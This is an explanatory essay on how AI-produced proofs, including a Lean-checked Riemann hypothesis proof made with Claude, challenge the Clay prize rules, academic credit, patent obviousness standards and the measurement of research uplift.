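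Juhász is suspicious of how convenient these answers are. Until recently most mathematicians seemed to prize problem solving, and many saw theory-building as a means to that end. Solving a famous century-old problem almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. The view that problems were only ever a way of developing theories began to spread after AI became good at solving them, and he thinks AI may soon build theories too. Roman Sauer drew a similar lesson from the October papers. His favourite technique, which had proved useful in places he hadn't expected, appeared in the model's solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever currently looks like a human quality.

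Juhász argues mainly that mathematics exists to enlarge public knowledge, whoever finds it. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse a cure that AI could find in weeks, because they value running the experiments themselves. He says anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems should explain how that would benefit the public.

The argument is convincing against bans but less useful for deciding what to reward, because a cure helps patients who don't know how it works, while a proof in pure mathematics does little until somebody can use its ideas. Juhász allows for this by speaking of proofs that people can read and check. The Unique Games paper passed Lean's check, but a specialist could not read it unaided. She got further by asking OpenAI's Astra model for two key claims, which it assembled from statements scattered through the paper. So models can supply part of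 the explanation, although in this case it took an expert to know which claims to ask for.

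## The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay prize

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person has read in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, under rules its board approved in 2018. The institute now has to decide whether a proof that only computers have checked in full is enough, and who should get the credit.

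### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula predicts how many there are up to any given size. The zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859, encodes how far the true count differs from the prediction. Riemann conjectured that all of the function's zeros, apart from a set that is easy to describe, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible control over the error. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's prediction is off by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000.

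Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, which describe, for example, how primes are spread among numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

### Four pages of text and 17 million lines of code

The announcement was a four-page note on Alpöge's website. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Alpöge estimated that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 20 years to read at 50 pages every working day.

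Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools compared its theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted that statement. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

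*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the note in which Alpöge described who did what. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis in a simpler number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution of an equation. If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes ten times at each solution, for example, there can be at most ten solutions. But counting how many times a polynomial vanishes involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

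Alpöge had seen a way around this in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding setting for primes. There he and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain's length should be the square root of the size of the numbers under study, so primes up to a million would need 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

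His account is the main evidence about the division of labour. He works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it, although doing so reduces his own share of the credit. The work took longer than OpenAI's October papers, most of which came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. If that is accurate, a person with the same model but no training in number theory would probably not have found this proof in 2026.

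### What the prize rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* sets three main conditions for a prize. The solution must have appeared in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. As evidence of acceptance, the institute may consider articles and books by independent researchers, conferences and awards. It then appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, before deciding on a prize.

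Alpöge's note and code on a website do not meet the first condition, so the two-year wait has not started. Even if a journal published the proof this month, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028. The institute may relax its requirements for the publication if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but that exception does not shorten the wait.

The institute doesn't accept direct submissions, and someone other than the solver can write the paper that starts the two-year wait. After Grigori Perelman posted his terse proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the institute helped pay other mathematicians to work out the details, according to Communications of the ACM. The wait began in 2007, when two pairs of mathematicians published their explanations. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, and he refused it.

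### Why the institute asks for understanding

The rules mention acceptance but not understanding. This hardly mattered in 2018, because mathematicians usually accepted a major proof only after some of them had understood it. With Lean, they can check a proof by computer and accept it even if nobody has understood it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and says the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute concedes that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold. It says it chose the problems to deepen people's understanding of mathematics and lead them to new methods, so a correct answer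 that nobody can follow achieves only part of that purpose.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said there would be no award until mathematicians had extracted enough knowledge from the proof that people can understand. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) reports that he also told the BBC that the rules came from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

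The two-year wait is now much less useful for finding errors, because the Lean checks were more thorough than any referee could be. But it still gives mathematicians time to explain the proof and trace where its ideas came from. The institute alone decides what counts as general acceptance, so it needs no rule change to insist that mathematicians understand the proof.

### Credit for earlier work

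Under the rules, the institute will also pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If so, the institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation, recommend that its author share the award, or both. If it can't settle who deserves the credit, it may give no prize.

The rule came up in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to another of the institute's problems. The problem asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay well-behaved or can break down, with quantities such as speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's result was that they can. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakdown without any outside force on the fluid. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes their result as stronger than OpenAI's.

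Two days after the institute responded to OpenAI's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted the rule on earlier work. The user imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, because their research programme had led to the result and the institute could not give the prize to an AI. The institute has not endorsed this idea. The rule refers to including earlier authors in an award, which suggests that they would share it with a solver rather than replace one. But the institute has the final say on what its rules mean, so it could interpret this one more broadly.

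OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize, but the institute monitors the field itself and nobody has to apply. It could still recognize the two mathematicians, or the people at OpenAI who worked on the result. Alpöge has not said whether he would claim the Riemann prize. Bridson thinks mathematicians care more about fair recognition than about the money, and the citation could give some recognition to people who receive no money.

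The rule is harder to apply to the Riemann proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so hundreds of people could claim a small share. Stepanov is an obvious candidate for the citation. OpenAI is another, because Alpöge's timeline of the work, which ends with the proof of the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, begins with a result about Stepanov's method that the company announced on 6 October. OpenAI's October papers name no human authors, so the institute could name only the company for that result.

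### Understanding as a separate contribution

Two weeks before the Riemann proof appeared, Charles-Albert Lehalle, an applied mathematician at École Polytechnique, published an argument for rewarding explanation. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026), he argues that besides establishing that a theorem is true, a paper presents its authors' choice of problem and angle of approach, which he calls an "intension", and a chain of reasoning whose steps others can criticize, improve and reuse.

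Pythagoras' theorem shows what he means by an "angle". One proof cuts up areas and rearranges them, and another compares the sides of similar triangles. The two proofs draw on different ideas and suggest different further questions.

The chain of reasoning matters because some steps are weaker than others. Suppose the first step of a proof needs a mild assumption, the second a restrictive one, and the third none. If the author presents them separately, readers can see that the second step limits the theorem and that they can reuse the other two. If the author merges the first two steps, the theorem still holds, but readers can no longer see where the restrictive assumption comes in. Lehalle calls the limiting steps weak links and the reusable ones strong links. He warns that someone who asks an AI for any valid proof may get one made only of weak links, and nobody would know.

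Lehalle objects that a Lean script proves the theorem without stating its angle or pointing out the links. This is only partly true of the Riemann proof, because its library is already divided into small statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which include definitions and intermediate results. Software can list what each one relies on, but a selection of the few dozen that matter, with reasons, is missing. Lehalle accepts that AI assistants may one day extract such a selection from Lean code, so his argument shows that explanation is a separate task from proof, but not that only people can do it.

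People who use AI to produce long proofs have also faced the task of finding out which ideas make an argument work and whether they apply elsewhere. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a book written with AI, treats this as something left to do after the argument is complete. It cites the mathematician Martin Hairer's point that someone who digests an AI's argument may well find a clearer and simpler way to present it.

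### The case for the theorem alone

However, anyone can now use the theorem. Mathematicians have spent a century proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof removed that assumption from all of them.

For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalized hypothesis holds. Later work showed that, for a 100-digit number, the test only needs to run a quick check with each whole number up to about 106,000. Once the hypothesis is proved, any number that passes all these checks is certainly prime, and the person running the test does not need to know why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems without reading the proofs. Many rely on the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, but few have read the thousands of pages that prove it.

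This is a good argument for recognizing the proof as a contribution before anybody explains it, but a weaker one for leaving it unexplained. As Pagel points out, almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false, and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant zeros. The proof therefore replaced a very strong belief with certainty. She expects the 17 million lines to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody yet knows what or where they are. If she is right, much of the proof's value will come from its methods, which are hard for people to use until somebody describes them.

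### What would count as an explanation

A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. They also posted an edition about four times as long that is meant to be more readable.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. It works through only the simplest case in full and takes some other results from the Lean code.

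Proving those thirteen statements on paper would give people a proof they could check without Lean, which is a reasonable minimum. A fuller explanation would also say why a shorter chain of theta lifts would fail and which steps are weakest. Alpöge expects the method to reach the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers still more functions, so the explanation should show which steps would need to change. The most convincing evidence of a good explanation would be a mathematician outside the project using one of the proof's ideas to solve a different problem.

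Readability is not enough either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in the draft, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

Whoever explains the proof can expect credit through papers, invitations and perhaps other prizes. How much credit they get should depend on how soon somebody else would have explained it. Rubinstein finished a 164-page first version of a guide the day after the announcement, so a long guide written with AI may soon be weak evidence of skill. Finding the idea that makes the proof short, or applying it in another field, would be stronger evidence as long as models can't easily do the same. Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, but if models speed this up, Anthropic's own staff may do much of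 it first.

The Clay Institute's rules allow it to divide a prize among several solvers and to include people who did earlier work, but they don't mention anyone who explains a solution afterwards. The mathematicians who made Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture acceptable got no share of his prize. If the institute waits for people to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its award will depend on work that its rules don't reward. It could fund that work, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, or change the rules to give the explainers a share.

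## Subtracting what AI can do: a proposal and its precedent in patent law

The Clay Institute can take years to settle the credit for one proof, but a hiring committee may have a few weeks for several hundred papers, so it needs a simpler rule. In August, Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposed one in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). Under Guo's rule, anyone who judges a paper as human research should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even parts that a person did by hand.

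Guo would credit authors for what remains after the subtraction, which includes choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. The standard for correctness is the same whether or not the author used AI.

Guo would apply the same subtraction to every paper rather than use AI-text detectors, because prose style does not reliably reveal hidden AI use. Someone who works through ten pages of algebra by hand would get no more credit than a colleague who had a model do it. Authors would therefore lose nothing by admitting they used AI. Guo still wants them to disclose what the tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, and would give modest extra credit for a clear account of failed attempts.

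Guo expects people to keep a share of the credit because AI is strongest where someone can test each candidate answer, as in searching for counterexamples, checking deductions and comparing many routes to a proof. Guo compares the tools to high-speed rail, which takes passengers much farther but doesn't choose where they go. But by Alpöge's account, Claude suggested a key idea in the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so even decisive observations may not stay on Guo's list for long.

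### One paper, part by part

Suppose nobody has studied which damaged chessboards dominoes can cover. A mathematician asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after someone removes two. She notices that every domino covers one black and one white square. If the missing squares have the same colour, the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover it.

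She then proves that they always can if the missing squares have different colours. She draws a closed path through all 64 squares, which the two gaps cut into stretches of even length. A program confirms the result for all 2,016 pairs of missing squares, of which 992 have matching colours. Finally, she writes the paper.

Suppose a standard model doesn't propose her question when it has only the earlier literature. Given the question, it tries many arrangements but never uses the colours. Once somebody mentions the colours, it finishes the proof in minutes.

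| Part of the paper | Can the model reproduce it? | Credit under Guo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | Yes |
| Noticing the colours | No | Yes |
| Proving the remaining case | Yes, once told about the colours | No |
| Checking 2,016 pairs | Yes | No |
| Writing the paper | Yes | No |
| Answering for the result | No | Yes |

If she spent two days on the question and the colours and three months on everything else, the rule excludes nearly all her working time. This is harsh on a student who learned a lot in those three months, but it measures more accurately what the paper adds, since anyone with her idea could have finished the paper in an afternoon with AI.

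The table depends heavily on what the model was told. If a reviewer asks about each part of the paper separately, using the paper's own terms, the model may reproduce the observation about colours as well. The rule would then give the paper almost no credit, even though no model would have written it.

### Certifying the result and the contribution separately

Guo's rule determines how much credit a person deserves. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, want journals to judge that separately from whether the finding is sound. They argue that a published paper has always certified both that its claims hold and that a qualified person did enough to claim the work. Reviewers could check the two together when people did all the research.

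Lu and colleagues propose splitting review into two layers. In the first, reviewers check methods, evidence and clarity as they do now, and accept sound work even if it is fully automated. In the second, they grade the contribution against what the best available AI pipeline, a system that takes a project from question to manuscript, could have produced from the earlier literature. The examples in the table are theirs.

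| Grade | What the work required | Example from psychology |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing beyond the reach of the best pipeline | Testing whether a model trained on synthetic data about teenagers' social media use and depression also fits a real survey |
| B | Human judgement at an identifiable stage | Realizing that the link may look weaker in some cultures because teenagers there are less willing to report symptoms |
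| C | Rejecting an assumption that the field shared | Leon Festinger's 1957 theory that people adjust their beliefs to match their behaviour |

The domino paper would pass the first layer and probably get a B. An A doesn't mean the work has low value, since a large replication study could get one and be extremely useful. The operating-theatre schedule that the analyst found in an afternoon would get an A for the same reason, and hospitals could still trust it.

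To make the grades less subjective, editorial boards would agree on sets of problems for each field. An independent body would run the best AI pipelines on them, perhaps every three months, and journals would publish the best outputs in reserved slots. Reviewers could then compare a submission with actual AI work instead of relying on authors to be honest about using AI. In a study that Lu and colleagues cite, only about 0.1% of 75,000 papers disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals required disclosure.

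The evidence for the scheme is thin. Lu and colleagues tried it on two submissions that they had invented and graded themselves, which shows that the rules are consistent but not that different reviewers would reach the same grade. They also concede that people can recognize a grade C contribution only after it has opened up a line of research, whereas a journal has to assign the grade at submission. They propose giving the higher grade when reviewers hesitate between B and C.

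### The person of ordinary skill

Patent law has long compared inventions with what ordinary workers could do. In 1851 the US Supreme Court invalidated a patent on door knobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal. It called the change "the work of a skillful mechanic, not that of the inventor", according to the legal scholar Ryan Abbott in *Everything Is Obvious* (UCLA Law Review, 2019).

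Under section 103 of the current US patent statute, an inventor cannot get a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the filing date. Courts presume that this imaginary person knows all the relevant published work, called the prior art, but has only average ability and does not set out to innovate. To decide how skilled the person is, courts consider factors such as the education of people working in the field and how quickly the field advances.

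The parties argue about the level of skill because it affects the outcome. When Mobil sued Amoco over patents on catalysts for oil refining, Mobil's expert said the ordinary person had a bachelor's degree in chemistry or engineering and two or three years' experience. Amoco, which wanted the patents struck down, proposed a doctorate and several years' experience. The court chose a master's degree. Under Guo's rule, authors would have the same reason to argue for a weak baseline model, and their rivals for a strong one.

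The leading modern case, *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), concerned Teleflex's rights to a design that put an electronic sensor on the fixed pivot of a car's adjustable accelerator pedal. According to the opinion, an earlier patent already described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and manufacturers could buy the sensors separately. The trial court took the person of ordinary skill to be someone with an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, who knew about pedal systems. It found the combination obvious.

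The appeals court disagreed. It required a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the two, and the earlier pedal's designer had been trying to solve a different problem. The Supreme Court reversed and held the design obvious. It said the skilled person has ordinary creativity and is "not an automaton". In a passage that KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton* reproduces, the Court warned against relying too much on published articles, because in many fields people rarely write about obvious techniques. The same is true of research. Nobody may have published a paper linking a particular blood measurement to a particular disease, but anyone with the NHANES data could have thought of it.

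The appeals court had a good reason for its strict test. Once people have seen an invention, they can easily pick out the earlier pieces and conclude that anyone could have put them together. A written suggestion from before the filing date is evidence that this conclusion doesn't rest on hindsight. The Supreme Court accepted that hindsight distorts judgement but thought the appeals court had guarded against it too rigidly, according to the case summary in UNCTAD's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc. et al., 550 U.S. 398 (2007)* (2020).

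Like Guo's rule, the patent test does not depend on how much effort the work took. In the 1940s, US courts required a "flash of creative genius", which counted against inventions that came from long experimentation. Congress ended this in 1952, when it barred courts from denying a patent because of how the invention was made.

Patent law, however, requires courts to consider an invention as a whole rather than subtract its parts one by one, because almost every invention combines known elements. Both parts of the KSR pedal were known, and the dispute was about whether an ordinary engineer would have combined them. A fair version of Guo's rule should therefore give the model what was known before the paper and measure how much of the whole contribution it can produce.

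### Whether the skilled person uses AI

If ordinary workers use AI, the imaginary person presumably should too. Abbott argues that courts should add "technologies used by active workers" to the factors that determine ordinary skill. He calls a machine inventive if its output would qualify a person as an inventor had the person produced it. Once most people in a field solve problems by asking such a machine, he argues, the machine should become the standard for ordinary skill. Otherwise, people could patent the routine output of a common tool and stop everyone else from using that output.

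Abbott considers how a court might apply this. It could pick the systems with the largest market shares. It could then reject a patent if the invention would be obvious to any one of them, or only if it would be obvious to all of them. He prefers the second rule because it rewards developers whose machines do better than their competitors'. If two systems can each reproduce 30% of a field's inventions and their successes are independent, a court would reject 51% of the inventions under the first rule and 9% under the second.

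A court could test whether a machine can reproduce an invention, instead of asking people to imagine what the machine would find obvious. Abbott would limit the machine's time, since a program with unlimited resources might eventually produce anything. For a new refining catalyst, the court might give the machine all the public data and one day to work.

The bar would rise as machines improve. Abbott expects that everything may one day be obvious to commonly used computers, which would end patents in their present form. Perritt (2026) raises the same possibility for generative AI. This need not be a disaster under the usual economic argument for patents. The Supreme Court once wrote that patents should go only to inventions that nobody would have devised or disclosed without the prospect of one. If AI means that somebody else would have the same invention within a month, a twenty-year monopoly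 gives the public access only a month earlier. The contribution formula leads to the same conclusion.

Changing the skilled person may not be the best way to make the obviousness standard stricter. A post on the patent law blog Written Description (2018) agrees with Abbott that the standard should adjust as computers change the cost of inventing. But few cases seem to depend on exactly how skilled the person is. Courts disagree more about what counts as obvious to that person. Reviewers applying Guo's rule could likewise agree on a model and then argue about whether its output was close enough to the paper.

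An undeserved patent also does more harm than undeserved academic credit, because it stops other people from using an idea. Undeserved credit for a theorem leaves everyone free to use it, and the harm falls on competitors for jobs and journal space. Lu and colleagues therefore have a reasonable case for giving the generous grade in doubtful cases, but a patent office would have to be stricter.

### What patent offices have decided

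In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) asked the public how AI should affect the test. Its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists fifteen questions, including whether the "person" must be human, how the office should determine which AI tools are in common use in a field, and how to treat a model whose training data are more recent than the filing date. In earlier consultations, some people said AI could not affect the standard because machines are not persons. Others expected the ordinary level of skill to rise once conventional AI became widely available, though some warned that AI had not yet reached every field.

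The office has since settled a different question, who counts as the inventor. Its February 2024 guidance applied a test for joint human inventors to people working with AI. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that guidance in November 2025 because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The inventor must be a human who conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea" of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan.

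AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that, under the guidance, a result that a model finds by itself has no inventor unless a human forms a definite idea of every claimed feature. It is unclear whether reading and understanding the model's answer would be enough. If it isn't, a person who gives a model only a problem gets no patent, however surprising the answer. This is stricter than Guo's rule, which would still give the person credit for choosing the problem.

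European law requires less of the inventor. In *T 0528/25* (February 2026), an appeal board of the European Patent Office (EPO) ruled on a food container that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler attributed to his AI system, DABUS. The board confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but said that applicants can in principle name a person for an invention made with AI, because some human input is always involved. It cited a German ruling that the type and intensity of that input are not decisive. Thaler still lost because he named himself as the inventor on the form while insisting elsewhere that DABUS had conceived the container.

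The board added that an invention developed with AI can still be non-obvious, and it repeated an earlier ruling that how an invention was made does not matter. In *AI and inventive step*, the patent firm Carpmaels & Ransford concludes that applicants cannot avoid a higher standard by not using AI themselves.

Neither office yet assumes that the ordinary person uses a powerful AI system. In January 2026 an EPO judge said that the threshold for obviousness might have to change as the technology spreads (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*). In April, USPTO officials said that they were monitoring the question and might issue guidance (Snell & Wilmer, 2026, *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout*). The USPTO requires even its own generative AI tools to apply the conventional standard, according to Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still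 Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*. Journals and hiring committees that adopt Guo's rule would go further than either office has.

### Which model, and who could use it

Guo's baseline is "standard" tools, while Lu and colleagues use the best available pipeline. The difference matters when a company keeps its best model private. Suppose that a week before OpenAI's October release, a mathematician had submitted her own solution to one of the problems in it. Standard tools such as ChatGPT could not have solved the problem, but OpenAI's private model could have done so in a few hours.

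The patent comparison supports her. The ordinary person has the tools that people working in the field have, which don't include a model available only inside a company. OpenAI's manuscripts would count against later authors as published work, but an unpublished ability should not. Lu and colleagues also limit their benchmark to systems that others can check, meaning models that anyone can download and run or commercial ones with enough published detail to repeat the test.

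This protects outsiders, but it also favours the companies. If a laboratory's results are compared only with public tools, it can earn the top grade just by keeping its best model private. Lu and colleagues would require a laboratory to disclose when its private system is much stronger than the one it entered in the benchmark, and would allow others to challenge its grades. This advantage is not a problem in patent law, which exists partly to reward people who build better tools. The disclosure rule makes sense for academic credit, because a result obtained with a stronger private model is evidence of the model's strength but shows little about the people who ran it.

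Access also varies among ordinary researchers, so a mathematician who can't afford the best subscription would lose credit for work that wealthier colleagues can automate. Patent law accepts a similar unfairness by presuming that inventors know every relevant publication, including ones they could never have found. A journal can reasonably accept this unfairness too, because its readers gain little from a result that most of them could easily get. But a hiring committee judging a researcher's ability should consider what tools that person had.

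### Prompts, hindsight and budgets

Someone who tests whether a model can reproduce a paper has usually read it first, so their prompt may give away part of the answer. In the domino example, the question "Can dominoes cover this board?" gives nothing away, but "Can you use the colours of the squares?" gives away the main idea. Even telling the model that a surprising answer exists is a hint, as in the unit distance problem.

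European patent attorneys have thought through the same difficulty. Examiners at the European Patent Office identify the closest earlier technology, work out what problem the invention solves, and decide whether the skilled person would have solved it the same way. They must state the problem without hinting at the solution. In *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* (2025), Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues consider putting this problem to a model released before the filing date. They point out that the examiner formulates the problem only after seeing the invention, so nobody could have asked the model that question at the time.

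Some of the contribution may lie in asking the question, and a test that begins with the question cannot measure that part. European patent examiners distinguish between what the skilled person could have done and what they would have done. A model could have answered the domino question years ago, but that doesn't show that anyone would have asked it. Guo handles this by giving separate credit for choosing the problem, so a reviewer should judge the question before testing the answer.

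The number of attempts matters as well, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. If it finds the key idea in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 96% in thirty. Gierse and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether one success should make an invention obvious, how to treat contradictory answers, and who should run the model. A reasonable rule for research would be to allow roughly the time and money that people in the field spend on a problem of that kind, and to require that those people could recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. If the model produces 29 false proofs and a correct one, and nobody can tell them apart without a month's work, it has not made the result easy to get.

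First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems in mathematics, shows that people can set these conditions in advance. The organizers of its 2026 round used publicly available models, ran the queries themselves and allowed 24 hours, according to Harvard FAS. Thirty mathematicians then spent two days refereeing the answers to ten problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right, Scientific American reports. The problems were unpublished, so the models could not have learned the solutions from published papers.

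This takes too much expert time to repeat for every submission. Ten problems required sixty days of expert work, or six days per problem, although the referees graded more than one system. A committee could reserve such a test for prizes and disputed appointments, as Lu and colleagues propose. For ordinary papers, it would have to rely on a public record of what models can do and on the judgement of reviewers who use them.

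### Later models and the fixed date

Suppose a mathematician spent two years on a theorem and posted it in March 2025. By December 2026 a public model can prove it in an afternoon. If a committee subtracts what today's model can do, she gets no credit for the theorem, although no model could have helped her at the time. As models improve, the same calculation would eventually erase credit for most of the mathematics of the past century. The test would also be unsound, because the new model may have been trained on her paper.

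Patent law avoids this by judging obviousness as of a fixed date. An examiner reviewing a 2022 application in 2026 must decide what was obvious in 2022. Lu and colleagues adopt the same principle. They would compare each paper with the AI systems available when it was submitted, archive the benchmark, and never lower a grade because models have since improved. Guo's rule needs a similar clause to be fair.

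Enforcing a fixed date requires keeping old models. Researchers can download open models and run them years later, and Gierse and colleagues suggest that patent offices and law firms will need to do so. Companies often retire models offered only online, and then nobody can repeat the test. The archive that Lu and colleagues propose would preserve outputs on its chosen problems, but a dispute about any other problem would still require the old model.

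EPO appeal boards have refused to treat ChatGPT's answers as evidence of what a skilled person would have understood, because the answers depend on the wording of the prompt, the training data are unknown, and the model does not reflect knowledge at the relevant date. Using an archived model would address only the last of these objections.

The proposal also needs a fixed date for judging what AI could do. The KSR inventor swore that he had made his invention on 14 February 1998, and he filed his application on 26 January 1999. Under US law at the time, obviousness was judged as of the date of invention. For applications filed since March 2013, it has generally been judged as of the filing date, which is much easier to prove. The choice of date matters more for AI than it did for car pedals, because an AI model can become outdated in less than the eleven months between those two dates.

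If credit depends on a date that is easy to prove, an author who submits the day before a strong model comes out keeps full credit, and one who submits the day after may lose most of it. Amit Harlev, who spent three weeks making an AI proof readable, would have even more reason to hurry. US inventors can reduce this pressure by filing a provisional application, which secures the date if they file the full one within a year. Mathematicians could do the same with a dated preprint or a proof checked in Lean, if the first version already contains the idea they want credit for.

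Fixing the date protects credit for past work, but it doesn't make that work equally good evidence about the future. A prize committee should judge the mathematician with the 2025 theorem by the tools of that year. A department hiring her in December 2026 also wants to know what she can add when her colleagues all have the newer model. To find out, it would have to look at her recent work or ask her what she would try next.

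## Measuring research uplift when everyone already has AI

Under Guo's rule, a paper's contribution is what remains after subtracting what a model could have done. Studies of uplift measure how much more people achieve with a model than they would have without it. Both depend on the choice of baseline, which is harder when access to AI is routine because fewer people still work without it.

The usual way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. The organizers randomly choose which participants may use the AI system, and the rest work without it as a control group. Both groups attempt the same kind of task, and the organizers compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as the success rate or the hours needed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. The preprint authors who adopted language models, for example, may have been about to write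 more anyway. Randomizing balances such differences on average, so a large gap between the groups probably comes from the AI system.

### One trial, two uplift figures

Suppose three groups in a trial attempt a difficult data analysis. The success rate is 20% with the tools of 2021, 50% with last year's model, and 60% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 10 points over last year's model.

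A government that wants to know how many more people can now do the task needs the larger figure, which measures the total effect of AI since 2021. The smaller figure, 10 points, measures the effect of one release, which a laboratory needs to know when deciding whether to pay for an upgrade. A reader who saw only the smaller figure might conclude that AI barely helps.

The smaller uplift also takes a much larger trial to detect. For an 80% chance of finding the 40-point difference at the usual significance threshold, the organizers need about 20 people in each group, compared with about 385 for the 10-point difference.

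In February 2026 the research organization Active Site published a randomized trial that found no significant uplift from AI among 153 novices in biology laboratory work. About 5% of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the control group, which had only the internet.

### METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known uplift trial with experts. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

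Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. METR paid $150 an hour, and the developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. Because the same person worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers mattered less. The outcome was the change in working time:

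change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Each task was defined before random assignment, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or code changes. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can increase both without raising productivity, since it may write longer code for the same purpose or lead people to split one change into several.

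The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists a 38% reduction.

The slowdown is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured result still matters, because most recent estimates of uplift come from asking people.

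Even this control group had access to some AI. When the coin flip ruled out AI, METR banned chatbots and AI autocomplete but allowed search engines, some of which use AI to produce their results.

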